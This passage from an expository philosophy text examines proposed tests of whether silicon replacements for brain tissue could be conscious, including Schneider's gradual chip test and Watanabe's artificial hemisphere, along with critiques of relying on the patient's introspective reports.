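The conflict counts against the theory only if we should believe the substitute's reports as much as the original's. A biological theorist denies that we should, for the same reason that she doesn't believe Robot. If the substitute would say the same thing with or without experience, its reports can neither confirm nor refute her theory.

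Hoel could reply that a theory is not scientific if no report can test it. But scientists can test integrated information theory on living people, whose brain activity and reports both change when they fall asleep or wake up. Those tests might give them good reason to trust the theory about people, though no report could show whether it also holds for silicon.

Hoel thinks a theory can avoid the dilemma if it ties consciousness to continual learning, since a fixed network can't replace one that keeps changing with experience. He therefore argues that present language models, which don't learn continually, aren't conscious. He limits the strict argument to replacing an entire system and leaves open what a partial replacement would show.

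### Schneider's chip test

Susan Schneider proposes carrying out such a replacement and asking the patient about it at each stage. She worries that silicon might be unsuitable for consciousness. Carbon forms far more kinds of compounds than silicon, which is one reason life uses it, and she thinks the chemistry might matter to consciousness too. She also points out that people do many complicated things without conscious thought, such as driving a familiar route, so a silicon brain might do everything unconsciously.

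Udell and Schwitzgebel describe the chip test that she set out in her 2019 book *Artificial You*:

1. Surgeons choose a brain region smaller than any that the main theories treat as crucial to consciousness.
2. They temporarily suppress the region's activity and let a chip do its work.
3. The patient examines her own experience to find out whether anything is missing.
4. If she notices a loss, the surgeons stop, and the engineers try to improve the chip.
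5. If she doesn't, the surgeons move on to the next region and continue until the whole brain is silicon.

If the patient reaches the end without noticing a loss, Schneider thinks we have good reason to believe that the chips support consciousness. Failing the test would not show that they can't, because the engineers might have made a mistake. She doesn't trust what an all-silicon person says about being conscious, but she trusts a patient who has just received one small chip, because replacing a single small part is unlikely to eliminate either intelligence or consciousness.

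Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the gradual operation ends with the same all-silicon brain that Schneider refused to trust. She needs a reason to believe the patient at each stage, and late in the process the patient's brain is almost entirely silicon. People who think silicon can be conscious don't need the test, while those who doubt it should also doubt the patient's reports. Udell and Schwitzgebel add that going slowly doesn't protect against error, because it is sometimes easier to slide into a mistake gradually.

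The slow approach helps if a loss might show. Suppose the surgeons install 100 chips, and each one removes a little of the patient's experience. If each loss had an independent one-in-twenty chance of making her notice something, the chance that she would notice nothing would be 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. A report of no change would then be strong evidence that the chips were not removing anything. But if the chips preserve function so well that no loss could show, she would be certain to notice nothing, and a hundred reports would provide no more evidence than one.

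Schneider has some reason to expect a loss of experience to show, because she doesn't think chips could copy neurons in every detail. She sets aside "sham" chips, which engineers would deliberately design to signal to the rest of the brain that an experience was present when it wasn't. But Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that an honest engineer who wanted a chip to send the same signals as the tissue might build one that did this too. If the chip sends the right response to the introspection module, the patient will say she is thirsty, whatever the engineer intended.

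Udell and Schwitzgebel think the test might still be useful to people who care about how the brain is organized at a scale between single neurons and overall behaviour, including defenders of integrated information theory. Gradual replacement requires each chip to work with its neighbours, so it would be less likely to produce a machine that behaved like the patient but was organized quite differently inside. The test could therefore show that the large-scale organization had survived, but not how each chip produced its signals, which integrated information theory also treats as important.

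### Watanabe's artificial hemisphere

In *From Biological to Artificial Consciousness* (2022), the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe proposes replacing half the brain at once as a test. Each hemisphere deals mainly with the opposite half of what a person sees, and the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres, connects the two hemispheres. Surgeons have sometimes cut this bundle to treat severe epilepsy. If a picture appears only on the left side of such a patient's view, he typically says he saw nothing, because speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. Yet his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, can pick out a matching object.

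In Watanabe's test, surgeons would separate the hemispheres and place dense arrays of electrodes across the cut fibres. The electrodes would connect one living hemisphere to an artificial one that did the work of the other. The subject would then look at a scene that covered both sides of his visual field. If he experienced it as one scene, Watanabe would conclude that the artificial hemisphere was conscious and that its experience had joined with his.

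The reasoning depends on how little visual detail passes between the hemispheres. The fibres connecting their early visual areas mostly carry information about a narrow strip down the middle of the visual field. The living hemisphere would therefore receive too little information to produce a detailed picture of the far side by itself, so if the subject experienced that side in detail, the device would have to be supporting the experience.

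But the subject doesn't need a detailed picture in his living hemisphere to say that he sees one. Even in a healthy person, what the left hemisphere says about objects on the left depends largely on signals that cross the corpus callosum. If the artificial hemisphere sends the same signals, the subject will describe the objects correctly and say that the scene looks whole. Whenever he wonders what is at the far left, he will get an answer. He might be like someone who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on every time he opens the door.

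This is the same problem as in the partial brain case, where the right signals made a person believe she could see although her visual system was gone. Watanabe's test is still better than the late stages of Schneider's in one respect, because the hemisphere that produces speech is alive. A biological theorist has no reason to doubt that this hemisphere is conscious or that it can judge its own experiences. She will doubt only its reports about the other side, which are based on signals from the device.

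If the subject said that the left half of the scene was missing, the engineers would know that the artificial hemisphere was not sending the right signals. If he said that he saw everything, they would know that it was working well enough to help a living brain see. His being conscious would not be further evidence, since people who have lost a whole hemisphere to surgery are conscious too.

In both Schneider's and Watanabe's tests, the person who wants to know is meant to have the operation herself, so that she doesn't have to rely on someone else's report. But if the chip preserves function, her beliefs depend on the same signals as her words. If she had lost the experience of red, she would feel just as sure that the card looked red and that it matched her memory of the day before.

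Some philosophers think that having an experience gives a person evidence that nobody without the experience could have. On this view, a patient who still experienced red after the operation would know that she did, while a patient who no longer did would only think she knew. But both would give the same answer, so their reports would not help a surgeon decide whether to offer the operation to the next patient.
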